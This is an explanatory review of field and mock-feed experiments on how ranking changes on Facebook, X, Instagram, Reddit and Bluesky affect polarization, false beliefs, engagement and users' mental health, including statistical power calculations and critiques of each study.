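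Still, many of the answers in these studies seem to have been given quickly. Users who set 38 values in little more than ten minutes had only seconds for each, and knowledge and wisdom are what people would name if they wanted to sound respectable. Deliberate choices can also be partisan, like the survey answers on Twitter that favoured the user's own side.

A platform could find out more by randomly assigning similar users to different starting settings and telling them how to change them. If people have considered wishes and act on them, the groups' settings should become more alike over the following weeks. If people keep their starting settings out of inertia, the differences will remain, as they did for many people with like counts.

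The timing of the question also matters. Facebook asks for details right after someone taps "Not interested", when the post that annoyed them may still be on the screen. It could ask again a week later and show a few of the posts it had down-ranked because of the request, including some the user might regret missing.

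## Testing effects on beliefs and political hostility

To test whether down-ranking hostile posts or unreliable sources leads people to believe fewer false claims or dislike their political opponents less, researchers randomly assign some people to a changed feed and others to an unchanged one, then survey both groups. The surveys are needed because a platform's exposure data only show how much less of this content people saw. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause.

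Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. They usually ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees, about the average in one large American sample from 2024.

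### Who controls the feed

Researchers have changed people's feeds in several ways, each with its own limits.

| Method | What researchers can change | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Working inside the platform | Any part of the feed, on phones and computers | The company has to agree, and it supplies the data |
| Browser extension | The posts on a website and their order | It misses phone apps, and few people will install it |
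| The platform's own settings | Only what the platform offers, such as a chronological feed | People may switch back |
| Custom feed on an open network | The whole ranking | The network's users may be unusual |
| Mock feed | Everything | People read strangers' posts for a few minutes |

A browser extension lets researchers test ranking changes without the platform's permission. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues used an extension that collected the first posts Facebook, X or Reddit was about to show, usually 30 to 50 of them, and sent them to the researchers' server for re-ranking. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so both groups waited equally long for the page. But the extension didn't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. The team also had to contact more than 250,000 people and spend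 over $400,000 to get 9,386 participants.

### How many people a test needs

Changes to a feed tend to shift political attitudes by a few hundredths of an SD, if at all. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. A simple comparison of two equal groups then needs:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

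To have a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations (SD), a test needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people per group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a difference of 0.03 SD, this gives 15.7 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

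Some people dislike the other party far more than others do, whatever their feed shows, and this accounts for most of the variation in their answers. Researchers can remove much of this variation by asking the same questions before the experiment and adjusting for the earlier answers. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the number of people needed for the same precision falls to 1 − r² of the original. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36%.

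| True effect | People per group, simple comparison | With baseline answers (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 140 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,280 |

Researchers can also pool several treatments into one larger treated group. Stray and colleagues did this with five rankings, each tested on 1,300 to 1,450 people, with 2,729 people in the control group. A pooled result only shows whether such rankings work on average.

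The benefit shows in their standard errors, which measure the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For polarization, the standard error was 0.017 to 0.019 SD for single rankings and 0.012 SD for all five together. If the researchers had compared only the 3,739 answers to their final survey, with no baseline, it would have been about 0.036 SD. An estimate generally has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so the effect of 0.027 SD that they reported would not have been significant in that comparison.

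A large platform can easily put 17,400 people in each group, but the test needs 17,400 survey answers from each group. If 5% of users answer, each group has to contain about 350,000 people.

### Removing untrustworthy sources

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 US election, that hid posts from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. Hiding posts is a stronger treatment than demoting them. It cut exposure to untrustworthy sources in people's feeds by about 70% on both platforms but had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs.

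Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation at UTS in Sydney, gives more detail in an essay republished by the university. The researchers treated a source as untrustworthy once Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice. For three months, they removed posts by such sources from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 volunteers. On each platform they measured ten outcomes, including whether people believed false claims, whether they could tell false claims from true ones, how polarized they were and how much they trusted the media.

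The researchers also measured exposure across 231 million adult US Facebook accounts. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw, and 0.1% on Instagram. But about 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of all the content from these sources. The most exposed 2.5% got roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from Pages and groups from such sources.

The experiment cut untrustworthy content by 70%, which removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook participant viewed each day, or 1.2% of the feed. If those three posts were 70% of the untrustworthy ones, a participant would otherwise have seen about 4.3 a day. Over three months, the removals come to about 270 of more than 22,000 posts. On Instagram, the experiment removed about 12 of 1,050 daily posts, or 1.1%.

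Rizoiu objects that the researchers could remove only what Meta had detected. Any source that fact-checkers hadn't caught twice counted as trustworthy, including accounts that influence operations keep replacing to avoid detection. Unflagged but misleading posts, like the vaccine stories described earlier, could have stayed in the feed. This objection is sound, so the result applies only to known repeat offenders. But a platform relying on fact-checkers' verdicts could penalise only those sources, so the result is still directly relevant to that kind of policy.

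His second objection is that the control group wasn't using normal Facebook. From around early November 2020, Meta ran 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of falsehoods among all users. By one estimate, they cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. Even if they had applied throughout the experiment, undoing them would raise the number of removed posts from three to about four a day, still less than 2% of the feed, so the measures can't explain much of the null result.

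The small dose is a better explanation, at least for the typical user, whose feed hardly changed. It works less well for the people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand, because they lost far more of their feed and the researchers still found no effect, although the estimates for this group are less precise. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who encounter such content already hold strong views and may seek it out to support them. Three months without it may do little to change views they formed over decades.

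An average can also hide rare harm. If untrustworthy posts shifted one user in a thousand by one SD and did not affect anyone else, the average would move by 0.001 SD, and detecting that with a simple comparison would take nearly 16 million people per group. An average effect of zero therefore offers little reassurance to a platform worried about a few people acting on a dangerous falsehood.

Rizoiu also notes that 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees and that all the measurements came through Meta's systems. However, the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, and the team registered its outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient ones. The experiment can no longer be repeated in the United States because Meta has ended fact-checking there. The researchers warn that exposure to falsehoods could now increase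 considerably.

### Switching to a chronological feed

In another study from the same collaboration, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The users spent much less time on both platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

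The change affected several kinds of content at once. On Facebook, people saw fewer uncivil posts but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* puts the increase in untrustworthy content at more than two-thirds. If incivility and misinformation both raise hostility, their effects could have cancelled out.

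Bagchi and co-authors objected that this comparison made Facebook's algorithm look better than it normally was. The emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the control group's algorithmic feed, so some of the gap came from temporary rules and not from the usual ranking. The 24% estimate that Rizoiu cites comes from their re-analysis.

As a rough illustration, suppose the emergency measures cut the number of untrustworthy posts in the ordinary algorithmic feed from 100 to 76. A chronological feed with two-thirds more than 76 would contain about 127, which is 27% more than the ordinary algorithmic feed, rather than 67% more. This assumes that the measures ran throughout and did not affect the chronological feed, so the true correction is probably smaller.

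The objection matters for anyone who cites the experiment as evidence that Facebook's algorithm suppresses misinformation, but it does less to explain why attitudes didn't change. The measures reduced misinformation in the control group's feed, which made the difference in misinformation between the groups larger than it would normally have been, and attitudes still didn't change. However, the measures may also have reduced angry content in the control group's feed, which would have made the groups more alike in that respect.

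### Switching an algorithm on

An experiment that turns an algorithm off may miss effects the algorithm has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked active American users which feed they had been using, then randomly assigned each to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample of 4,965 people included some who stayed on their usual feed, some who turned the algorithm off and some who turned it on for the first time in a while.

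| Measure (effects in SD) | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

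Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on current issues towards conservative positions, and turning it off didn't move them back. On an index of all the policy and news questions, turning it on had an effect of 0.12 SD. Turning it off had an estimated effect of 0.02 SD, also in the conservative direction, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a 0.12 SD shift in the opposite direction.

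Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Users who turn the algorithm off keep many of the accounts it introduced, so their chronological feeds change too. After seven weeks on the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

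This would help explain the null result from 2020, because everyone in that experiment had already been using the algorithmic feed. It also matters for testing demotion, because when a platform starts demoting a group of accounts, existing follows stay in place. A test on established users could therefore miss an effect the policy would have on new users.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this explanation. Only 24% of the sample had been using the chronological feed, which users have to actively choose on X, and people who choose it may react differently to the algorithm. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and similar traits didn't change the results, but it can't adjust for differences such as a stronger wish for control. The results also seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The experiment covered one company in one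 summer, and because it tested the whole algorithm, it doesn't identify which kind of post made the difference.

### Moving hostile posts down

Chronological feeds and source bans change many things that have little to do with hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi and colleagues tested the narrower idea that feeds polarize people by showing them polarizing posts. During the 2024 US election campaign, a browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes in people's X feeds, much as Jia and colleagues had used GPT-4 in a mock feed. The extension then moved those posts down for some people and up for others.

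The experiment lasted ten days and included 1,256 users. Re-ranking shifted their feelings by about 2 degrees on the 100-point scale, whereas demotion in the mock feed had lowered animosity by about 5 points. A smaller effect makes sense on a real feed, where political posts are mixed with sport, jokes and other content.

The researchers split the participants between two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, which left each sample small for detecting an effect of this size. About 727 people were in the experiment that moved hostile posts down, and about 529 were in the one that moved them up. By the formula above, even with equal groups, a simple comparison in the larger experiment would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.21 SD or more. That is about 7 degrees if the SD of the thermometer gap is 35 degrees, as it was in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The 2-degree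 result therefore depends on having good measures of the same people beforehand. A larger replication was also needed because small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, since smaller estimates from the same design would not have been significant.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 participants to a control group or one of five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months, from before the 2024 election until early 2025. Polarization fell slightly under all five rankings, though the researchers don't have enough data to say which worked best.

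| Ranking | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts with constructive qualities, such as compassion | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Bridging with toxic posts demoted | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar posts | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
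| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The pooled fall of 0.027 SD included a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap. The researchers compare this to reversing two and a half years of growth, since the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. The 1.5-degree drop alone just misses statistical significance at the 5% level, but the change in the full index, which also includes questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party, is significant at that level.

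Polarization fell because participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts. It is debatable whether cooler feelings towards one's own party are an improvement, but participants also became somewhat more trusting of people in general. There was no significant change in empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, and even people whose feeds contained extra news did not know more about it.

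### The ranking that demoted toxic posts

Of the five, the one that moved toxic posts down the feed is the most relevant to a platform considering demotion. It used the Perspective scores described earlier, without adding or removing any posts. On average, posts moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50, which is a much bigger change to the feed than removing three posts in 250.

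Polarization fell by 0.042 SD, with a 95% range of roughly 0.01 to 0.08. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because testing five rankings makes it more likely that one looks effective by chance, and the result would narrowly miss significance under a strict correction for that. The ranking that promoted the same constructive qualities without penalising toxic ones had a smaller effect, which suggests that demotion contributed, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

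It appears to have had only minor drawbacks, since participants didn't report a significantly worse experience, unlike those who got added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The researchers don't know why those two rankings did worse, but both added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow.

Time on the platforms changed in different directions.

| Minutes per day on a computer | Facebook | X | Reddit |
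|---|---|---|---|
| Average use | 5.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Change when toxic posts moved down | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Reported change for all five rankings | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

With toxic posts demoted, people spent about 7% less time on Facebook and 12% less on Reddit, but 16% more on X. Their total time across the three didn't change significantly. The researchers can't explain the pattern, but it contradicts the assumption that any departure from a platform's own ranking must reduce the time people spend there.

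The headline time figures in the bottom row may describe the two bridging rankings better than all five rankings. They match the separate figures for those two to within a thousandth of a minute. A plain average of the five individual results for X gives an increase of only about 0.13 minutes, because people in the diverse approval group spent half a minute less on X.

The sample also has limits. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, so dropouts probably didn't create the effect, but those who stayed for months may not be typical.

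### Beliefs about facts and about other people

The field experiments found little sign that a new ranking changes people's factual beliefs, but in a mock feed it can. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, ran a two-stage experiment with 1,500 people in total. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the steps.

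1. **Collect reactions.** Five hundred Americans, half liberal and half conservative, upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short arguments on six topics.
2. **Build the feeds.** The researchers used those votes to choose posts in five ways: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, and by how much a post was likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs.
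3. **Measure the change.** A thousand new participants stated their beliefs on the six topics, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again.

Showing people posts approved by their own side left them with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other method did. People still thought well of these posts and described them as insightful. This is another case where users' good ratings didn't mean that a feed served them well, assuming they wanted accurate beliefs.

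The alternatives had less consistent effects. Choosing posts that both sides approved of brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. Choosing posts for accuracy improved people's judgements on some topics. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) says neither approach was best in every situation.

Participants gave their second answers right after reading the posts, and nothing else competed for their attention. On a real feed, three relevant posts might be scattered among hundreds of others, and a month might pass before anyone asked users what they believed. The experiment shows that the choice of posts can change beliefs, but it can't be used to predict how much beliefs would change on Facebook.

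Brady and colleagues studied the beliefs people form about each other from their feeds. They used Bluesky, a small social network whose open design let them build complete rankings of their own. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

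Before the election, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and afterwards it contained nearly 80% more. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly.

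The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts compared with the engagement feed, and gave people a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Because the feed combined three changes, the experiment can't separate the effect of demoting toxic posts from that of demoting the most prolific users. Bluesky's users lean left, which may affect how much hostility towards the other party they see.

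A feed could correct people's beliefs about how hostile their network is without changing how hostile they are themselves, and a platform might reasonably care about both. If people overestimate how acceptable abuse is, some may eventually join in, although Brady's team found no sign of that within two months.

### Why some experiments find an effect and others don't

Some of the disagreement is within the margins of error. The ranges below for Gauthier and colleagues' results are approximate, calculated from the published estimates and significance levels.

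| Change to the feed | Effect on polarization (SD) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm switched on | −0.004 | −0.04 to +0.03 |
| X's algorithm switched off | +0.002 | −0.03 to +0.03 |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, all five rankings | −0.027 | −0.05 to −0.003 |
| Same experiment, toxic posts demoted | −0.042 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

The ranges overlap. An experiment can find no significant effect and still be unable to rule out a fall of 0.03 SD. The same is true of the test on untrustworthy sources. Without baseline answers, even a single comparison using all 16,000 volunteers would have reliably detected only effects of about 0.04 SD or larger. These null results are good evidence against large effects, but they don't contradict a small one.

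The treatments also differed, and in the post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team argues that this is the most likely reason its results differ from Meta's. Besides the experiments described above, the Meta collaboration tested feeds without reshared posts and feeds with less content from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarization. None of these changes targeted hostile language, while Piccardi's re-ranking and the toxic-demotion ranking did. The argument fits most of the evidence, but adding news reduced polarization about as much without demoting anything.

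Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. How warmly someone feels towards the other party may change with the tone of what they read that week, while belief in a false claim depends on whether they have heard it, whom they trust and what else they know. An intervention could therefore lower hostility without correcting false beliefs, which is roughly what happened in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But in Gauthier's experiment, views on current issues changed and polarization did not, so neither outcome is always easier to change.

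The studies also differ in setting. The Meta experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, while most of the positive results come from 2024 and include X, where politics takes up more of the feed. Even leaving a platform has had different effects at different times. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarization in 2018, but Rizoiu says later attempts to pay people to log off barely changed attitudes.

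Some of these tests probably understate what a platform could achieve. If participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did half of their scrolling on phones, where the extension couldn't work, and the effect is proportional to exposure, re-ranking everything they saw would double the effect, from 0.027 to 0.054 SD. A platform that re-ranked everyone's feed would also change what participants' friends saw, and might change what publishers produce. These expectations are reasonable, but experiments on scattered individuals can't confirm them.

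Re-ranking that targets hostile posts probably reduces political hostility a little. The evidence comes from two experiments that used similar methods, were run by overlapping groups of researchers and found effects close to the smallest they could detect. There is no comparable evidence that removing known untrustworthy sources changes the average user's beliefs within a few months.

A platform could settle much of this by running its own test of the toxic-demotion ranking, on phones as well as computers, with enough people to detect an effect of 0.03 SD. It should include new accounts as a separate group because, if Gauthier and colleagues are right about follows, the effect should be larger for people who haven't yet chosen whom to follow.

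## Testing whether users are better off

A ranking change can make users slightly less hostile but lonelier, or improve their day without affecting their politics. To find out whether users are better off, a platform has to measure their well-being or what they would choose. Every available measure only partly captures what users would prefer on reflection.

| Instrument | What it can show | Why it may miss reflective preference |
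|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How a change affects use within days | Moreish content raises it as well as valuable content |
| Long-run retention | Whether people keep coming back for months | People also return out of habit, or because their friends are there |
| Reports of experiences | How many users met with bullying, say, or learned something useful | Users may accept some bad experiences for the sake of good ones |
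| Satisfaction | How users rate the service as a whole | It rarely moves enough for anyone to detect |
| Well-being and clinical scales | Whether mood or symptoms change | Someone may knowingly accept some stress to stay informed |
| Payment people require | How much they mind seeing something | It depends on income, and on how well they can foresee the experience |
| Later or deliberated judgement | What users choose after experience and explanation | It is slow to collect, and inertia and respectable answers can still distort it |

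### From time spent to well-being

Time spent is the easiest outcome to measure, but early figures can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test of a mostly chronological feed in which time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Longer holdouts solve that problem. On Twitter, users the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Longer tests give a better estimate of how much people use the platform, but they don't measure whether people are glad to use it.

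Surveys about specific experiences come closer to measuring whether users are better off. Meta's TRIPS survey ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey") asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered problems such as bullying, nudity, misinformation or impersonation in the past seven days. People can report harassment that a classifier misses, because whether a remark hurts depends on who made it and what else is going on in the reader's life. In a 2020 test, Instagram found that recent product changes hadn't reduced the share of users reporting bullying but had made the bullying they reported less severe, a benefit that counting cases alone would have missed.

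The Neely index, developed by the University of Southern California's Neely Center, covers good experiences too. It asks whether in the past two weeks people had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, experienced something that affected them negatively, or saw something bad for the world. Stray and colleagues combined the four answers into one score for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where it fell slightly. A combined score can hide changes that offset each other, since someone who loses touch with friends but sees fewer insults may end up with the same total. The question about the world is also hard to interpret as a measure of the user's own welfare, because a user could answer "yes" after reading an accurate report of a massacre.

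Ranking changes hardly move users' overall satisfaction. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interaction", one of the largest changes it has made. The number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%. An internal document from 2020 called such satisfaction measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were of equal size, the survey would reliably have detected an average difference of about 0.02 SD, so this is good evidence that any average effect was tiny. But as in the test on untrustworthy sources, an average near zero could hide harm to a small group. The holdout group also read posts by publishers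 who had adapted to the new ranking, so the comparison misses any effect shared by both groups.

Other tests have given similar results. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% and general well-being stayed the same. At their workshop, one platform advised that "a narrow scope works", since reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers is possible but making teenagers happier is much harder. For a platform that demotes abuse, this suggests first checking whether users report less abuse. Well-being is unlikely to improve unless they do, and even then it needs its own test.

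### What people did when toxic posts disappeared

The browser-extension experiment mentioned earlier provides the fullest evidence on toxic posts and engagement. In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, and recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group without notifying them. It hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies, and the average toxicity score of what these users saw was 73% lower than in the control group.

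| Measure | Effect of hiding toxic text |
|---|---|
| Engagement index, all three platforms | −0.054 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (9%) |
| Time on YouTube | −0.6 minutes a day (7%) |
| Time on Twitter | No significant change |
| Advertisements on Facebook | −2.3 a day (27%) |
| Time on other social and messaging sites | +1.8 minutes a day (22%) |
| Toxicity of users' own Facebook posts and comments | −30% |
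| Toxicity of users' own tweets | −25% |

The fall of 0.054 SD is similar in size to the 9% cut in Facebook time, because daily use varies so much that 1.3 minutes is only about 0.04 SD. Having less to read only partly explains the drop, since people scrolled through 23% fewer posts and comments on Facebook even when the hidden items are counted.

The evidence for the overall fall is somewhat fragile. When the researchers accounted for the similarity between days from the same person, the effect across all three platforms was significant only at the 10% level. The effects on Facebook engagement and on the toxicity of users' own posts were more robust.

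That last effect could also reach people outside the experiment. Rafael Jiménez-Durán, one of the researchers, suggests in ProMarket that it may multiply, because users who see fewer insults write fewer, so their friends see fewer too. Users may write fewer partly because they have fewer insults to answer, but their friends would benefit either way.

### Why engagement can rise while welfare falls

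People used the filtered platforms less and went elsewhere, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that this behaviour doesn't show that the filter made them worse off. The researchers describe a user who dislikes toxic posts but, on seeing one, can't resist opening the comments and perhaps replying.

| What happens | Minutes | Rest of the feed | Seeing the insult | Reading the comments | Total value |
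|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insult in the feed | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Insult, comments ignored | 20 | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Insult, comments read | 25 | 10 | −4 | +2 | 8 |

Once the insult is on the screen, opening the comments is sensible because it raises the total from 6 to 8. The click is good evidence that the user wanted to read the comments under that insult, but no evidence that they wanted the insult itself, which left them two points worse off and kept them on the platform five minutes longer. In the model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, people keep scrolling on impulse, whereas here a user with perfect self-control would produce the same misleading data.

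To test this, the researchers recruited 4,120 American adults for what looked like a transcription job. Each person transcribed two practice posts, the first of which was the same for everyone. The second was either toxic or mild. The toxic version either declared hatred of Black people or called the reader a moron, with a swear word. The corresponding mild versions declared hatred of Mondays or called the reader "very misguided". Participants could click to see the comments but weren't paid for doing so. They then named the payment they would need to transcribe 100 such posts. The lowest bidder would get the job and be paid the second-lowest bid, which gave participants a reason to bid the least they would accept.

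| Toxic version compared with mild version | Chance of opening the comments | Payment required |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful post | +9.4 percentage points | +$0.62 |
| Profane post | +2.8 points (not significant) | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Both together | +6.1 points | Not reported |

Overall, toxic posts drew 18% more clicks relative to the average. The hateful post seems to have increased clicks but lowered welfare, since people were more curious about it and wanted more money to read others like it. But the $0.62 difference is less than 5% of the average price of about $13, and it is no longer significant if the researchers leave out the pilot participants or keep only people who passed every comprehension check. The paper's abstract, revised in May 2026, still reports the extra clicks but no longer mentions welfare.

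People rated the profane post as more entertaining than the mild version, but the hateful post as less entertaining than the one about Mondays. This complicates demoting "toxic" content for readers' own good, because a single toxicity score counts both posts as the same kind of harm.

Payment is also an imperfect measure of welfare. A poorer person may accept less money to read hateful posts than a richer person who minds them just as much. And the amount people charge to type out strangers' posts may differ from what they would pay to keep such posts out of a feed full of friends' posts.

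### When hiding toxic posts made symptoms worse

A later experiment, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), measured mental health directly. It used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit, this time with four groups.

| Group | Share of participants | What the extension hid | Share of content hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | 20% | Nothing | 0% |
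| Random hiding | 20% | Items chosen at random | 6.0% |
| Toxicity | 30% | Items scoring above 0.33 for toxicity on Perspective | 7.6% |
| Toxicity and alienation | 30% | The same, plus posts that describe opponents as inferior or less than human | 9.0% |

The random-hiding group helps rule out the explanation that gaps in a feed are unsettling in themselves. If they are, people who lose random posts should feel worse too.

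Participants filled in two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety (GAD-7) and depression (PHQ-8), at the start and after six weeks. The questions ask, for example, how often in the past two weeks a person has had trouble relaxing or felt hopeless. The researchers ran the experiment during the 2024 US election campaign and again in the summer of 2025, and analysed data from 664 people in all.

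Hiding toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD, with a 95% range of about 0.05 to 0.25. That is 0.7 points on the 21-point anxiety scale and 0.9 points on the 24-point depression scale. The share of people who reached the cut-off for moderate symptoms on at least one scale rose by 12.1 percentage points, or by 9.3 points with a stricter cut-off for depression. When posts were hidden at random, symptoms were 0.08 SD lower than with no hiding, a difference well within chance. Twelve weeks after the start, people for whom the extension had hidden toxic posts still had symptoms about 0.13 SD higher, though fewer of them responded.

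The researchers' explanation is that toxic posts often come bundled with company. A friend's furious rant about her landlord is rude enough to trip the filter, but it also tells people that she is having a bad week. Without it they are spared some swearing and lose touch a little. Three findings fit this account:

- Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD.
- The harm was greater for people whose feeds held more posts from ordinary accounts and fewer from pages and public figures.
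- Symptoms rose by 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but by only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships.

The harm was also close to zero for political independents. The researchers think committed partisans missed arguments that mattered to them, often in posts from their own side. But politics can't fully explain the harm on Facebook, because only about 9% of the toxic posts that partisans saw there were political.

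Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured only the effects on people whose feeds they filtered, and they don't conclude that platforms should leave abuse alone. They cite evidence that hateful posts contribute to violence against minorities. They suggest three gentler measures: a warning with a "view anyway" button, a cut-off that each user sets, and lighter treatment of posts from peers than of posts from influencers and institutions. Their experiment didn't test any of these. Lighter treatment of peers is risky for bullied teenagers, because the worst posts they see come from classmates.

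### How far to trust the result

The finding is worth taking seriously, partly because the researchers registered the symptom scales as their main outcome before they began. When they followed the registered analysis exactly, the estimate was still significant, at 0.12 to 0.14 SD depending on whom they included. About half of the 1,394 people who enrolled did not complete the six-week survey, but the dropout rate was nearly the same in the treated and control groups.

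The size of the effect is harder to believe. The researchers had planned for about 2,578 participants but found recruitment more expensive than expected. With a standard error of 0.05 SD, only an estimate of roughly 0.10 SD or more could reach significance. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a study like this would find a significant increase about one time in six, and would then overstate it at least twofold. The effect also looks large beside those of leaving Facebook. In experiments the researchers cite, people who deactivated their accounts before US elections felt better by 0.06 to 0.09 SD. It would be odd if losing 8% of the posts on a computer screen hurt people more than quitting helps them, though it is possible, because quitting also ends the harmful parts of social media, such as envious comparison with other people's lives.

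The evidence for the loneliness explanation is weaker than the evidence for the symptoms. The researchers added the loneliness questions after seeing the first round's results, so the 0.34 SD comes from only the 171 people in the second round. They also left out one of the three standard questions by mistake. First-round participants answered the loneliness questions only at twelve weeks, when the difference between treated and control groups was 0.07 SD, which could be chance. Pooling the two rounds gives 0.21 SD. The measure of "peers" is also indirect. The researchers counted an account as a peer if only one participant had seen it, it had never been verified, and its posts usually got 20 likes or fewer, which fits many obscure strangers as well as many friends.

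The extension worked only on computers, where participants reported doing about 60% to 67% of their Facebook, X and Reddit use. A filter that also covered phones might have a larger effect. But not covering phones also slightly weakens the proposed explanation, because participants could still have seen their friends' angry posts there.

The extension hid toxic items instead of moving them down, which matters more for a platform considering demotion. On Reddit, it also hid the replies to toxic comments. If people were hurt because they lost contact, demotion should hurt them less, provided they scroll far enough to reach the friend's rant or visit her page.

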